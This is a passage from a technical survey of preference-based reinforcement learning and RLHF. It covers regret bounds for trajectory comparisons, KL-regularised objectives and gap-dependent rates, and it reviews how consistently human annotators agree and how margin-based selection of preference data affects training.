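When a person compares two trajectories, the label depends on each trajectory's return, which is the sum of its rewards over all steps. Small differences per step can therefore add up to a large difference in return. Suppose one way of behaving earns 0.1 more reward than another at every step. The table shows how many comparisons the learner needs to determine which is better, and how many it needs to estimate the 0.1 difference per step with a standard error of 0.01.

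| Steps | Difference in return | Comparisons to settle the order | Comparisons to estimate the difference per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2,400 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 28 | 510 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 9 | 230 |
| 50 | 5 | 6 | 600 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 22,000 |

Longer trajectories help at first because they magnify the difference in return. Once that difference exceeds about 2.4, the link function flattens enough to outweigh this benefit. Comparing 100-step trajectories then provides hardly more information about the reward per step than comparing single steps.

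Schlaginhaufen and colleagues analyse a learner that runs two policies in each round and sees which resulting trajectory a person prefers. Its regret averages the two policies' losses in expected return. The reward of each step is linear in d features, and a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards.

The algorithm fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood, then draws random weights from a normal distribution around the estimate. A standard reinforcement learning method finds a good policy for the random weights, and a person compares its trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. The randomness makes the learner explore without an optimistic search over policies, which is computationally intractable in this setting. The regret is of order

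√(d³T/κ),

apart from logarithms.

The minimum slope κ now depends on the length of the trajectories. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, returns lie between −10 and 10 and can differ by 20. At a difference of 20, the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which multiplies the regret bound by about 22,000. Comparing policies from successive rounds should make most differences much smaller than 20, but the proof uses the worst case.

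Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their bound with earlier ones. In 2021, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee proved regret of order d√T/κ for finitely many states, using the intractable kind of optimism. With ten features and a range of 5, their factor d/κ is about 1,500, while the newer bound's factor √(d³/κ) is about 390. A 2022 bound by Xiaoyu Chen and co-authors, of order d√(HT) for trajectories of H steps, has no slope factor because it assumes a linear preference model. Since no probability exceeds 1, a linear link over a range R has a slope of at most 1/(2R), but this limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/R.

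A second version of the algorithm collects trajectory pairs in batches and obtains labels only for those that seem most informative. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, it performed about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward and needed far fewer labels than the first version. The selection rule favours pairs whose features differ greatly in directions that past data cover poorly. It ignores the slope, so it can select pairs with a nearly certain outcome. If the feature difference becomes ten times as large and the reward difference rises from 1 to 10, the rule rates the pair as 100 times as informative, although the information in its label falls by a factor of about 43.

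### When outcomes are random

Choosing a better opponent helps less when the same policy can produce very different trajectories. Suppose policy X always has a return of 1, while policy Y has a return of 20 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Y has twice the average return but wins only 34% of comparisons with X, so a learner that counts wins would wrongly choose X.

To choose correctly, the learner must know whether Y's good outcome is worth more than 10. If it were worth 9, X would be better on average, and if it were worth 11, Y would be better. But the good outcome would beat X's trajectory 99.97% of the time in the first case and 99.995% in the second. To tell these cases apart, the learner needs either many comparisons or trajectories with intermediate returns.

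*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring regret differently. The learner compares each trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, and regret is how far its probability of winning falls below the best policy's. This removes the slope factor from the bounds but can change which policy is best. Against a reference that always returns 0, X wins 73% of the time and Y wins 55%, so X is better by this measure despite its lower average return.

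Each comparison in this setting receives labels from M sources, such as annotators or reward models. Every source may deviate from the ideal preference probability, but its deviations over T episodes add up to at most ω. If the learner knows how actions change the state, its regret is of order

√(T/M) + ω,

apart from logarithms and the number of features. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order in T, M and ω. With 10,000 episodes and four sources, the first term is 50. If the sources deviate by one percentage point on average, ω is 100. Increasing the number of sources to 16 would halve the first term but leave the second unchanged.

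If the learner must also learn how actions change the state, the regret has another term of order √T. This term does not shrink as M grows, because extra sources only label the same trajectories again. A learner that ignores the deviations and pools all labels as if they were unbiased can have much higher regret, of order ω√T, up to a maximum of T. The algorithm prevents this by giving less weight to the comparisons its current estimates are most uncertain about.

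### Gaps between policies and gaps between actions

In problems with several steps, the gap of an action is the return lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. The gap of a policy is the difference between the best expected return and its own. The two are related by

policy gap = expected sum of the action gaps along the policy's trajectories.

Large action gaps do not guarantee large policy gaps. If a policy makes one mistake with a gap of 1 in a state it reaches once in a thousand runs, its policy gap is 0.001. Most pairs of trajectories then contain no information about the mistake.

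Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show how action gaps reduce regret in ordinary reinforcement learning. Trajectories have H steps, and the probabilities of moving between states are linear in d known features. The learner knows the rewards but not these probabilities. If every nonzero action gap is at least Δ, the algorithm's expected regret is of order

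d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵,

apart from logarithms.

The algorithm acts on optimistic value estimates, so it can take a wrong action only if it overestimates the value by at least Δ. If it makes mistakes in L episodes, the overestimates add up to at least LΔ. They also add up to at most about d√(H³L), because the algorithm collects data in each of these episodes. So L is at most about d²H³/Δ², and the regret is at most about d²H³/Δ, which gives the first term.

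The dependence on H cannot be improved in general. Zhang and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order dH³·log T/Δ on some problem, where T is the number of episodes. But for moderate gaps, the second term of the upper bound is the larger one. With ten features, ten steps and a gap of 0.1, the first term is a million and the second is 100 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier bound of order d³H⁵/Δ is smaller here, at one billion.

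Gap-dependent results for preference feedback cover parts of this problem. RL-LOW extends to multi-step problems with known transitions, and Sekhari et al.'s multi-step version of AURORA uses comparisons of single actions. Neither result covers a learner that receives only comparisons of whole trajectories and must also learn the transitions. Schlaginhaufen et al. and Shi et al. give bounds for trajectory comparisons, but these bounds do not improve when gaps are large.

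The argument for ordinary reinforcement learning suggests a form for such a bound. If the errors over the L episodes with mistakes summed to at most √(d³L/κ), the same calculation would give regret of order d³/(κΔ). However, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do not prove their bound in this form, and their random exploration is optimistic only with a certain probability. Even if the argument worked, larger reward differences would not necessarily help, because when the reward range is large, doubling every reward doubles Δ but roughly squares 1/κ.

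## Does KL regularisation remove the need for a gap?

The bounds so far mostly compare the learner with a policy that always takes the best action. Engineers who fine-tune a language model usually aim for something else: high reward from a model that stays close to a reference policy π_ref, normally the starting model. In each state, the objective is

J(π) = average reward of π − (1/η) · KL(π, π_ref).

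The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over actions drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away. A small η makes moving away expensive, and as η grows the objective approaches plain reward. The policy that maximises J is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(η·r*(a)) / Z,

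where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The next table shows π* for the tides prompt if the reference policy picks each of the four responses with probability ¼.

| η | A | B | C | D | Reward lost compared with always picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.439 | 0.397 | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.00003 | almost 0 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.000005 |

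Regularised regret is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π̂ is the learner's policy. Ordinary regret is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. At η = 10, a learner that matches π* has no regularised regret, although it picks B more than a quarter of the time.

### Why regret becomes quadratic in the error

Suppose the learner estimates the reward as r̂ and returns the policy that would maximise J if r̂ were correct. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives r*(a) = [log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + log Z]/η. Substituting this into J leaves J(π) = [log Z − KL(π, π*)]/η, and therefore

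regularised regret = KL(π̂, π*)/η.

Now let e = r̂ − r* be the error, and let π_u be the best policy for the reward r* + u·e. As u goes from 0 to 1, π_u moves from π* to π̂. Write Z_u for the normalising constant of π_u. The first derivative of log Z_u is η times the average of e under π_u, and the second is η² times the variance of e under π_u. Writing out the divergence and integrating by parts gives

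KL(π̂, π*) = η² · ∫₀¹ u · Var_u(e) du.

The weight u integrates to ½, so the integral equals half the variance at some intermediate u. Dividing by η gives

regularised regret = (η/2) · variance of e under an intermediate policy.

This holds in every state, whatever the reward gaps. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, derived the result with η in place of η/2, which is correct as an upper bound. Adding a constant to every estimated reward in a state does not change the variance, so comparisons give the learner enough information.

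With the estimates of 1.94 for A and 1.96 for B, the greedy policy picks B and loses 0.1. The regularised policy with η = 10 picks B 55% of the time instead of the optimal 27%, and its regularised regret is 0.017. Halving the errors changes the estimates to 1.97 and 1.93. The greedy policy then picks A and its regret drops to zero, while the regularised regret falls to 0.004, about a quarter of what it was. Small errors shift the regularised policy only slightly, and J is nearly flat around its maximum, so the regularised regret is roughly proportional to the squared error. In the margin analysis, this was true of regret only when every gap was large.

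The older argument, which bounds regret by the error itself, also works for J and gives a bound that does not depend on η. If the squared error falls like 1/n, the learner therefore needs a number of samples of order

min{ η/ε, 1/ε² }

to bring its regularised regret down to ε. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the reward class, for η above 4 and ε below 1/256. With η = 10 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the learner needs 10,000 samples instead of a million.

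### Data for the intermediate policy

The variance in the identity is taken under a policy that depends on the unknown reward, so the learner cannot sample from that policy. Most assumptions in this literature ensure that the error is also small under this policy.

Zhao and colleagues solve the problem for Bradley-Terry comparisons with two stages of data collection. In the first, people compare responses from the reference policy until the estimated reward is within 1/η of the true one for every response, apart from a constant in each state. The learner then computes its best policy and collects the second batch of comparisons with it. Any intermediate reward differs from the first estimate by at most 2/η. This changes the exponential weights by a factor of at most e², and the normalising constant by at most another e². The second batch therefore covers every intermediate policy up to a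 factor of e⁴, about 55. The two stages together need

(η²D² + η/ε) · e^B

comparisons, apart from constants and the logarithm of the size of the reward class. Rewards lie between 0 and B, and e^B is the familiar cost of a flat link function. The coverage coefficient D² is the largest ratio between the squared error on a single response and the average squared error on responses from the reference policy. For a linear reward with d features, a well-chosen reference policy keeps D² of order d.

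Coverage affects only the first stage, whose size does not depend on ε. With η = 10, D² = 10 and ε = 0.001, the first stage takes 1,000 comparisons and the second takes 10,000, before multiplying by the factor e^B. Under a different coverage condition, which limits probability ratios for policies near the reference, Zhao and colleagues' bound multiplies η/ε by the coverage coefficient instead of adding a separate term for coverage.

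Optimism removes the coverage condition. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, let an online learner add an uncertainty bonus to its estimates, so that with high probability they are never too low. The error e is then never negative. Along the path from π* to π̂, the average of e² changes at the rate η·Cov(e, e²), and this covariance cannot be negative because e² rises with e. The average is thus largest at the end of the path, under π̂, which is the policy the learner actually plays. Whenever its regret is high, it also collects the data that reduce the error. Over T rounds the regularised regret is at most of order

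η · d · log(N·T),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is their eluder dimension, here in a version that adds up squared disagreements. For linear rewards this dimension itself grows like log T. The learner in this analysis observes noisy numerical rewards between 0 and 1. The paper states that known techniques extend the result to comparisons, but does not carry out the proof. It also obtains logarithmic regret for problems with several steps.

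### Sampling without a bonus

Computing an uncertainty bonus for a large class of reward functions takes a lot of computation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner with KL regularisation doesn't need one. In each round, their learner draws one response from the policy that is best for its current maximum likelihood estimate and the other from the reference policy. Without regularisation, a learner could stop trying a good response after a few unlucky labels. With KL regularisation and rewards between 0 and 1, every policy the learner might choose gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference policy. The learner therefore never abandons a response completely, and data from the reference policy cover all candidate policies.

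Their regret bound is of order e^η · d · log(N·T). The same method works on a fixed dataset, where it needs at least

6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. The factor before C is about 120 for η = 1 and 79 billion for η = 10, so the 1/ε rate is useful only when the penalty is strong. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Their simulations used six actions and η = 1, where e^η is only 2.7. Greedy sampling had slightly higher cumulative regret than optimistic methods, with similar growth over time. These results fit the theory but do not show what happens for larger η.

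The greedy method also covers general preferences, which may contain cycles. Because this setting has no reward, Wu and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two policies. Each policy's score is its probability of winning comparisons against the other, with a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. The target is the equilibrium of this game, and a policy's regret is the amount by which its score against its strongest opponent falls short of the equilibrium value. The equilibrium policy again reweights the reference policy exponentially, with each response's probability of beating the equilibrium policy in place of its reward. That probability also lies between 0 and 1, so the same limits on probability ratios apply. The offline bound for general preferences contains the factor e^(8η), and its constant is about 95,000 even for η = 1.

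### Bilinear preferences and a milder dependence on η

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, avoid the exponential factor by assuming more about the preferences and the data. Each response has d features, and an unknown matrix Θ determines the outcome of a comparison:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)), with Θᵀ = −Θ.

The condition on Θ ensures that the probabilities of the two outcomes add to one. The model allows cycles. For example, with two features, Θ can be chosen so that the product equals the sine of the angle from a to b. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle then form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time.

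The proof requires only that the penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic. Let ℓ be the distance between the learner's policy and the opponent policy that does best against it. Strong convexity implies that the regret is at least of order ℓ²/η. A separate calculation shows that it is at most of order ℓ × error + error². Together, these bounds limit ℓ, so the regret is at most of order (η + 1) × error².

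For greedy sampling, the result is regularised regret of order

min{ η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min, d²·√(T/C_min)·log T },

apart from the slope of the link function. The bound requires a known exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space, and C_min measures how much they vary in the least covered direction. With C_min = 1 and ten features, the first expression becomes the smaller one after about 2.1 million rounds for η = 1, and after about 390 million for η = 10, ignoring constants.

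If the learner explores with the reference policy instead and makes no assumption about its variety, the regret bound under KL regularisation has a factor of e^η in place of 1/C_min. Lee and colleagues calculate that the earlier greedy analysis gives η³·e^(9η) in their model, so the new dependence on η is much smaller but still exponential. A second, explore-then-exploit algorithm has regret of order √(η·r·T)/C_min², where the rank of Θ is at most 2r. This bound grows faster with T but has no explicit polynomial factor in d, which helps when there are many features and relatively few rounds.

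### Other penalties

KL is one of a family of penalties called f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a) over the reference policy. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends logarithmic regret to this family for Bradley-Terry comparisons, so its theorem also gives an optimistic result for KL with comparisons. The theorem requires the reference policy to give every response a positive probability, and the derivative of f to be invertible and undefined at zero. The condition on f excludes total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence, but allows KL, forward KL (with the two policies swapped) and a sum of KL and chi-squared.

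Their regret bound is of order η·C_f·d·log(N·T), where C_f measures how strongly a change in reward can change the logarithm of a response's probability. Differentiating the formula for the optimal policy shows that this sensitivity is 1 for KL, 1/(1 + 2x) for the sum of KL and chi-squared, and x for forward KL, where x is the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a). C_f is the largest sensitivity over all responses, so with forward KL it can be very large when the policy strongly favours a response that was rare under the reference. With the sum, C_f is below 1, but close to 1 if the policy makes some response much less likely than the reference does.

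In simulations with ten actions, the sum of KL and chi-squared gave smaller regret than KL alone. However, regret is measured against each penalty's own optimum, and a stronger penalty keeps that optimum closer to the reference policy, where it is easier to reach. Smaller regret therefore does not mean that people receive better responses.

Wu and colleagues also propose an algorithm that samples the responses whose probabilities are most sensitive to errors in the reward. It outperformed their optimistic algorithm in the simulations. Its guarantee, a regularised regret of order 1/T for the final policy, holds only in the limit of many comparisons.

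The table summarises the bounds, leaving out constants, the number of candidate functions and the slope of the link function.

| Result | Feedback | Bound on regularised regret | Coverage | Dependence on η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | comparisons with a reward | ε after η²D² + η/ε samples | reference policy covers every response | linear once ε is small |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | numerical rewards | η·d·log T | none | linear |
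| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | comparisons, with or without a reward | e^η·d·log T | none online; offline, data cover the reference policy | exponential |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | bilinear preferences | min{η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min, d²·√(T/C_min)·log T} | exploration policy covers every feature direction | linear at first, then none |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | comparisons with a reward | η·C_f·d·log T | positive reference probabilities | linear, times C_f |

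### Converting back to ordinary regret

How much reward does a policy with small regularised regret lose? Suppose the reference policy gives the best action a probability of at least p in every state. Always taking the best action then costs a KL penalty of at most log(1/p)/η. Its value under J cannot exceed that of π*, and the learner's average reward is at least J(π̂), because the penalty is never negative. Hence

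ordinary regret ≤ regularised regret + log(1/p)/η.

To make the last term equal to ε, the learner has to choose η = log(1/p)/ε. Now suppose that the variance of the reward error under every intermediate policy is at most v/n, where v does not depend on η. The regularised regret is then at most ηv/(2n), and reducing it to ε takes

n = v · log(1/p)/(2ε²)

samples, so the sample size is again of order 1/ε². For comparisons of responses from the reference policy, the condition on the variance holds with v of order D²·e^B·log N.

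A better conversion could not avoid this without further assumptions. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose rewards differ by g, π* loses g/(1 + e^(ηg)) on average, even when the reward is known exactly. This loss is largest, about 0.28/η, when g is about 1.28/η. If gaps can have any size, keeping the loss to at most ε therefore requires η to be at least about 0.28/ε. The 1/ε² rate also agrees with the earlier lower bound from wrongly ordered pairs, which applies to every learner, including one that uses KL regularisation in training.

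For an online learner, the conversion adds T·log(1/p)/η to a regularised regret of order η·d·log T. The best η and the resulting total both grow roughly like √T. The conversion weakens the exponential bounds for greedy sampling the most. With p = ¼ and ε = 0.1, η is about 14, and the factor e^(2η+1) in the offline bound is already about three trillion.

### With a uniform gap

If every gap is at least g, a much smaller η is enough, because π* gives the other actions exponentially small probabilities. The learner's policy differs from π*, however, so its errors need a separate argument. Let Δ(a) be the reward gap of action a. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which bounds an average under one distribution in terms of another, gives

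(η/2) · ordinary regret ≤ KL(π̂, π*) + log(average of exp(ηΔ/2) under π*).

The first term on the right is η times the regularised regret. In the average, the best action contributes at most 1. Any other action has probability at most (π_ref(a)/p)·exp(−ηΔ(a)) under π*, so all of them together contribute at most exp(−ηg/2)/p. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x,

ordinary regret ≤ 2 × regularised regret + (2/(ηp)) · exp(−ηg/2).

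Setting η = (2/g)·log(g/(pε)) makes the last term at most ε once ε is small enough. Under the same assumption about the variance, the regularised regret reaches ε after

n = v · log(g/(pε))/(gε)

samples. The table compares the two cases for p = ¼ and g = 1. The tides prompt would have this gap without response B, and ordinary regret is at most 3ε throughout.

| ε | η without a gap | Samples | η with a gap of 1 | Samples |
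|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 69v | 7.4 | 37v |
| 0.01 | 139 | 6,900v | 12 | 600v |
| 0.001 | 1,390 | 693,000v | 17 | 8,300v |

The gap produces this saving even without the penalty. When every gap is at least g, the greedy policy from the offline analysis also has regret of order 1/(gn), with no logarithmic factor and no η to choose. If the estimates are reliable in every state separately, its regret falls exponentially. A regularised policy with fixed η cannot match this, because π* itself assigns positive probability to worse actions. Online, the conversion gives regret of order d·(log T)²/g, which has one more factor of log T than the (log T)/gap rate for a learner with finitely many actions.

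The gain from regularisation therefore depends on why engineers use the penalty. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper describes it as a safeguard against overfitting, for example when a model fills its answers with bold words or emoji to raise its learned reward. Their 2025 paper adds that a policy which always gives the best response does not suit a generative model. If engineers choose η for these reasons, it need not grow as they collect more data, and the 1/ε rate applies to the policy they want. If they only want the highest true reward, they have to weaken the penalty as the data grow, and without a gap they lose the faster rate.

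The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues also notes that developers have trained strong open chatbots with fewer than 100,000 samples, and suggests KL regularisation as a possible reason. Clear preferences, or a reward that depends on only a few hidden features, could also explain this, as earlier sections described. The size of the training sets is not enough to distinguish between the three explanations.

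## Do human preferences show smooth rewards and clear gaps?

Clear preferences could explain why developers can train good chatbots on modest preference datasets. To check whether people's preferences are clear under the margin condition, researchers would need to find the share of prompts whose preference gap is at most t, for a range of small t. Luo and colleagues call their condition "verifiable through estimated winning probabilities", but published datasets rarely contain enough labels to estimate those probabilities accurately.

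In many open datasets, each annotator rates a different set of responses, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out. One label per pair gives no information about how often the preferred response would win again. Two labels give a little more. If p is the winning probability and g = p − ½, two independent annotators agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2g².

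The agreement rate in a dataset therefore determines the average of g², but not how many gaps are small. The next table shows three very different datasets with the same agreement rate.

| Preference gaps | Two annotators agree | Share of pairs with a gap of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.289 for every pair | 66.7% | 0% |
| spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 | 66.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 for a third of pairs, 0 for the rest | 66.7% | 67% |

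The first row has a uniform gap, the second has α = ½, and the third satisfies no margin condition with a positive exponent if ties count as close calls. Collecting four labels per pair would add only an estimate of the average of g⁴. To measure a gap of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01, a researcher needs 2,500 labels for that pair. Only 2% of pairs in the second row have a gap that small, so finding about 20 of them this way would take 1,000 pairs and 2.5 million labels. Fitting a beta distribution to the winning probabilities would need fewer labels. However, a beta distribution has a positive density at one half, so the fit would give α = ½ regardless of the labels.

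The condition also concerns the gap between the best action and each of the others, but a typical dataset contains two responses per prompt, and perhaps neither is the best available. Suppose the rewards of candidate responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The best response then leads the second-best by an average of 1.13 with two candidates, 0.73 with four and 0.54 with ten. The exponent a is 1 in each case, but small gaps become more common as the number of candidates grows. Finally, the prompts would have to be a fair sample of those that users send.

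### How often people agree

Agreement rates limit how clear preferences can be on average, and people do not always agree even with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons in total after three days. They preferred the same response again in 68.0% of them. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, chance could explain the difference.

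Agreement between different people depends heavily on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two annotators agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive in only 56.0% of cases, which corresponds to a root-mean-square preference gap of 0.17 by the formula above. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of items and exactly two agreed on another 52.54%, so two randomly chosen annotators gave the same label about 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

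When annotators can declare ties, many disagreements turn out to be mild. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two annotators comparing research ideas preferred opposite ideas in 10.0% of cases and gave the same answer in 44.0%. In the other 46%, only one of them saw a tie. Forcing a choice would have turned many of those ties into arbitrary picks and made people look more opposed than they were. *TaP* (2025), which also allowed ties, reports human agreement close to 80% on 300 prompts.

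Some much higher figures describe data from which researchers have removed disagreement, so a margin exponent estimated from such data would mostly reflect the filtering. These figures are often weighted kappas, for which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The raw labels for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had a kappa of 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar annotations of each pair and dropped pairs on which these still differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping ties raised it to 0.878. The successor to that dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports 0.890 for 40,476 samples. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept all annotations and found a kappa of 0.389 for the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref.

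Luo and colleagues single out InstructGPT's dataset as an early RLHF dataset with high consensus. OpenAI's 2022 paper on that model reported that its training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This rate corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 0.34, but it would also result if labellers chose at random on 54% of pairs and all agreed on the rest.

### Three reasons for an even split

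A winning probability near one half can mean that two responses are about equally good, that annotators answered carelessly, or that people firmly disagree. The table gives an example of each. With a reward difference of 3, a careful person picks the preferred response 95.3% of the time.

| Cause | A's winning probability | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
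| A and B have equal rewards | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone prefers A by 3, but 90% of labels are coin flips | 0.545 | 50% | 50% |
| Half of people prefer A by 3, half prefer B by 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 91% |

In the last row, one group picks A with probability 0.953 and the other with probability 0.047, so the average is exactly one half. Maximum likelihood therefore fits a reward difference of zero, and the pooled data show no gap even though everyone has a strong preference. Regret under the fitted reward is zero whichever response the system gives. But if the system always gives A, half of its users get a response worth 3 units of reward less to them than the other one, an average loss of 1.5 per user.

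Collecting more labels solves the problem only in the second row, where A's win rate settles at 0.545. Asking the same people again reveals firm disagreement, and a tie option helps identify responses that people consider equal.

Groups of different sizes can even produce a gap in favour of the wrong response. If 60% of people prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 10, A wins 57% of comparisons, but B's average reward is 2.2 higher if we can compare rewards between people.

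Firm disagreement seems to be common. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs, and in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of 12,000. Zhang and colleagues call preferences diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

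Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why people disagreed. Response length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects taste rather than careless labelling, but their evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the text of the responses. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their answers, so inconsistency within each person could also account for part of the disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring each annotator's inconsistency to check whether labels express real preferences.

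Reward models tend to predict a clear preference even when annotators see a tie. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a leading Bradley-Terry reward model gave its favoured response an average winning probability of 0.76, compared with 0.84 on pairs with a clear human preference. A reward model's predicted gaps are therefore a poor substitute for the gaps between people's choices. Training on pooled labels can also work against a minority. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), DPO increased the model's reward margins for the majority's choices, while its margins for the minority's choices were negative and kept falling.

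### Asking how strong a preference is

Annotators can also state how strongly they prefer a response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests on HelpSteer3 whether the strength some annotators report predicts another annotator's choice. The results support using reported strength as a guide to agreement, but they do not show that each step on the rating scale represents the same increase in preference, or that the labels accurately measure confidence.

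People may find it easier to judge which of two preferences is stronger, such as whether A beats B by more than C beats D. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on such judgements. In principle, they could rank the gaps on different prompts. A ranking alone does not determine the margin exponent a, because squaring every gap preserves the ranking but halves a. The exponent also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps, which people could reveal by comparing differences among three or more responses to the same prompt. For example, if A's lead over B is as large as B's lead over C, then A's lead over C is twice as large as either.

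Chittepu and colleagues have not yet collected preference strengths from people. They used scores that language models had assigned, or asked GPT-4.1-mini which preference was stronger. In the experiment with scores, the version of their method that weighted all preferences equally ordered 80.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71.2% for ordinary DPO and 71.1% for a version that gave strong preferences more weight. But a larger reward model rated the responses of the version that favored strong preferences above those of ordinary DPO on 62.4% of prompts, compared with 57.8% for the equal-weight version. A learner can improve its accuracy on weak preferences and still choose worse responses, because accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, while regret depends on the size of the reward gap.

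### Do close pairs hurt training?

Several studies estimate the gap of each training pair and train on only some pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models score the responses. About half of its 61,000 pairs differ in score by less than 1. Pang and colleagues divided the pairs into three groups by score difference and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the difference, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses.

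Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Less is More* that training on the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs with the largest estimated margins gave win rates 3 to 8 percentage points higher than training on the whole dataset. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt and trained on pairs with different margins. Pairs with small margins gave poor results, but no choice of pairs made the model worse than it was before DPO. The best results came from pairing a response about two standard deviations above the average reward with one about two below it, rather than the highest-reward response with the lowest.

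Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, seem to find the opposite. Training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases. However, they measure the gap as the reward an already trained model assigns to the preferred response minus the reward it assigns to the other. The gap is negative when the preferred response gets the lower reward, and negative gaps count as the smallest. If more than 10% of pairs have negative gaps, the selected 10% are the pairs where the model's rewards most strongly contradict the labels. Many of these may not be close calls. Deng and colleagues exclude such pairs, so the two results do not directly conflict.

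Under the Bradley-Terry model, close pairs have noisy labels, but maximum likelihood allows for that noise. If close pairs damage training, Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model of preferences, or the training method may be the cause. Pang and colleagues suggest that DPO can reduce the probability of both responses when they are similar. They therefore apply DPO only to pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.5, and train the model to imitate the preferred response in the other 7,387 pairs. This raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but the win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Imitation ignores the rejected response, so the gain does not show that the close comparisons were informative.

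The value of a pair also depends on the model being trained. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each of 5,000 pairs would improve a model's performance on validation data. Pairs with a medium estimated effect were the most useful, while those with the largest led to overfitting. The same pair could help one model and harm another, even though the gap in human preference between its two responses was the same.

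These experiments provide little evidence about the margin condition, because models rather than people supplied the gaps. Models often disagree on these gaps. In Deng and colleagues' data, margins from an external reward model correlated only weakly with those implied by a DPO-trained model. Human agreement also need not rise with the estimated gap. *STATe-of-Thoughts* divides its pairs into small, medium and large, apparently by the gap in a language model's scores, and human agreement was 58.4%, 51.5% and 58.3% respectively.

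### What remains unmeasured

No one seems to have published an estimate of a margin exponent from human preferences on real prompts, or of the smoothness β of human rewards. Luo and colleagues test their theory only on simulated rewards and labels.

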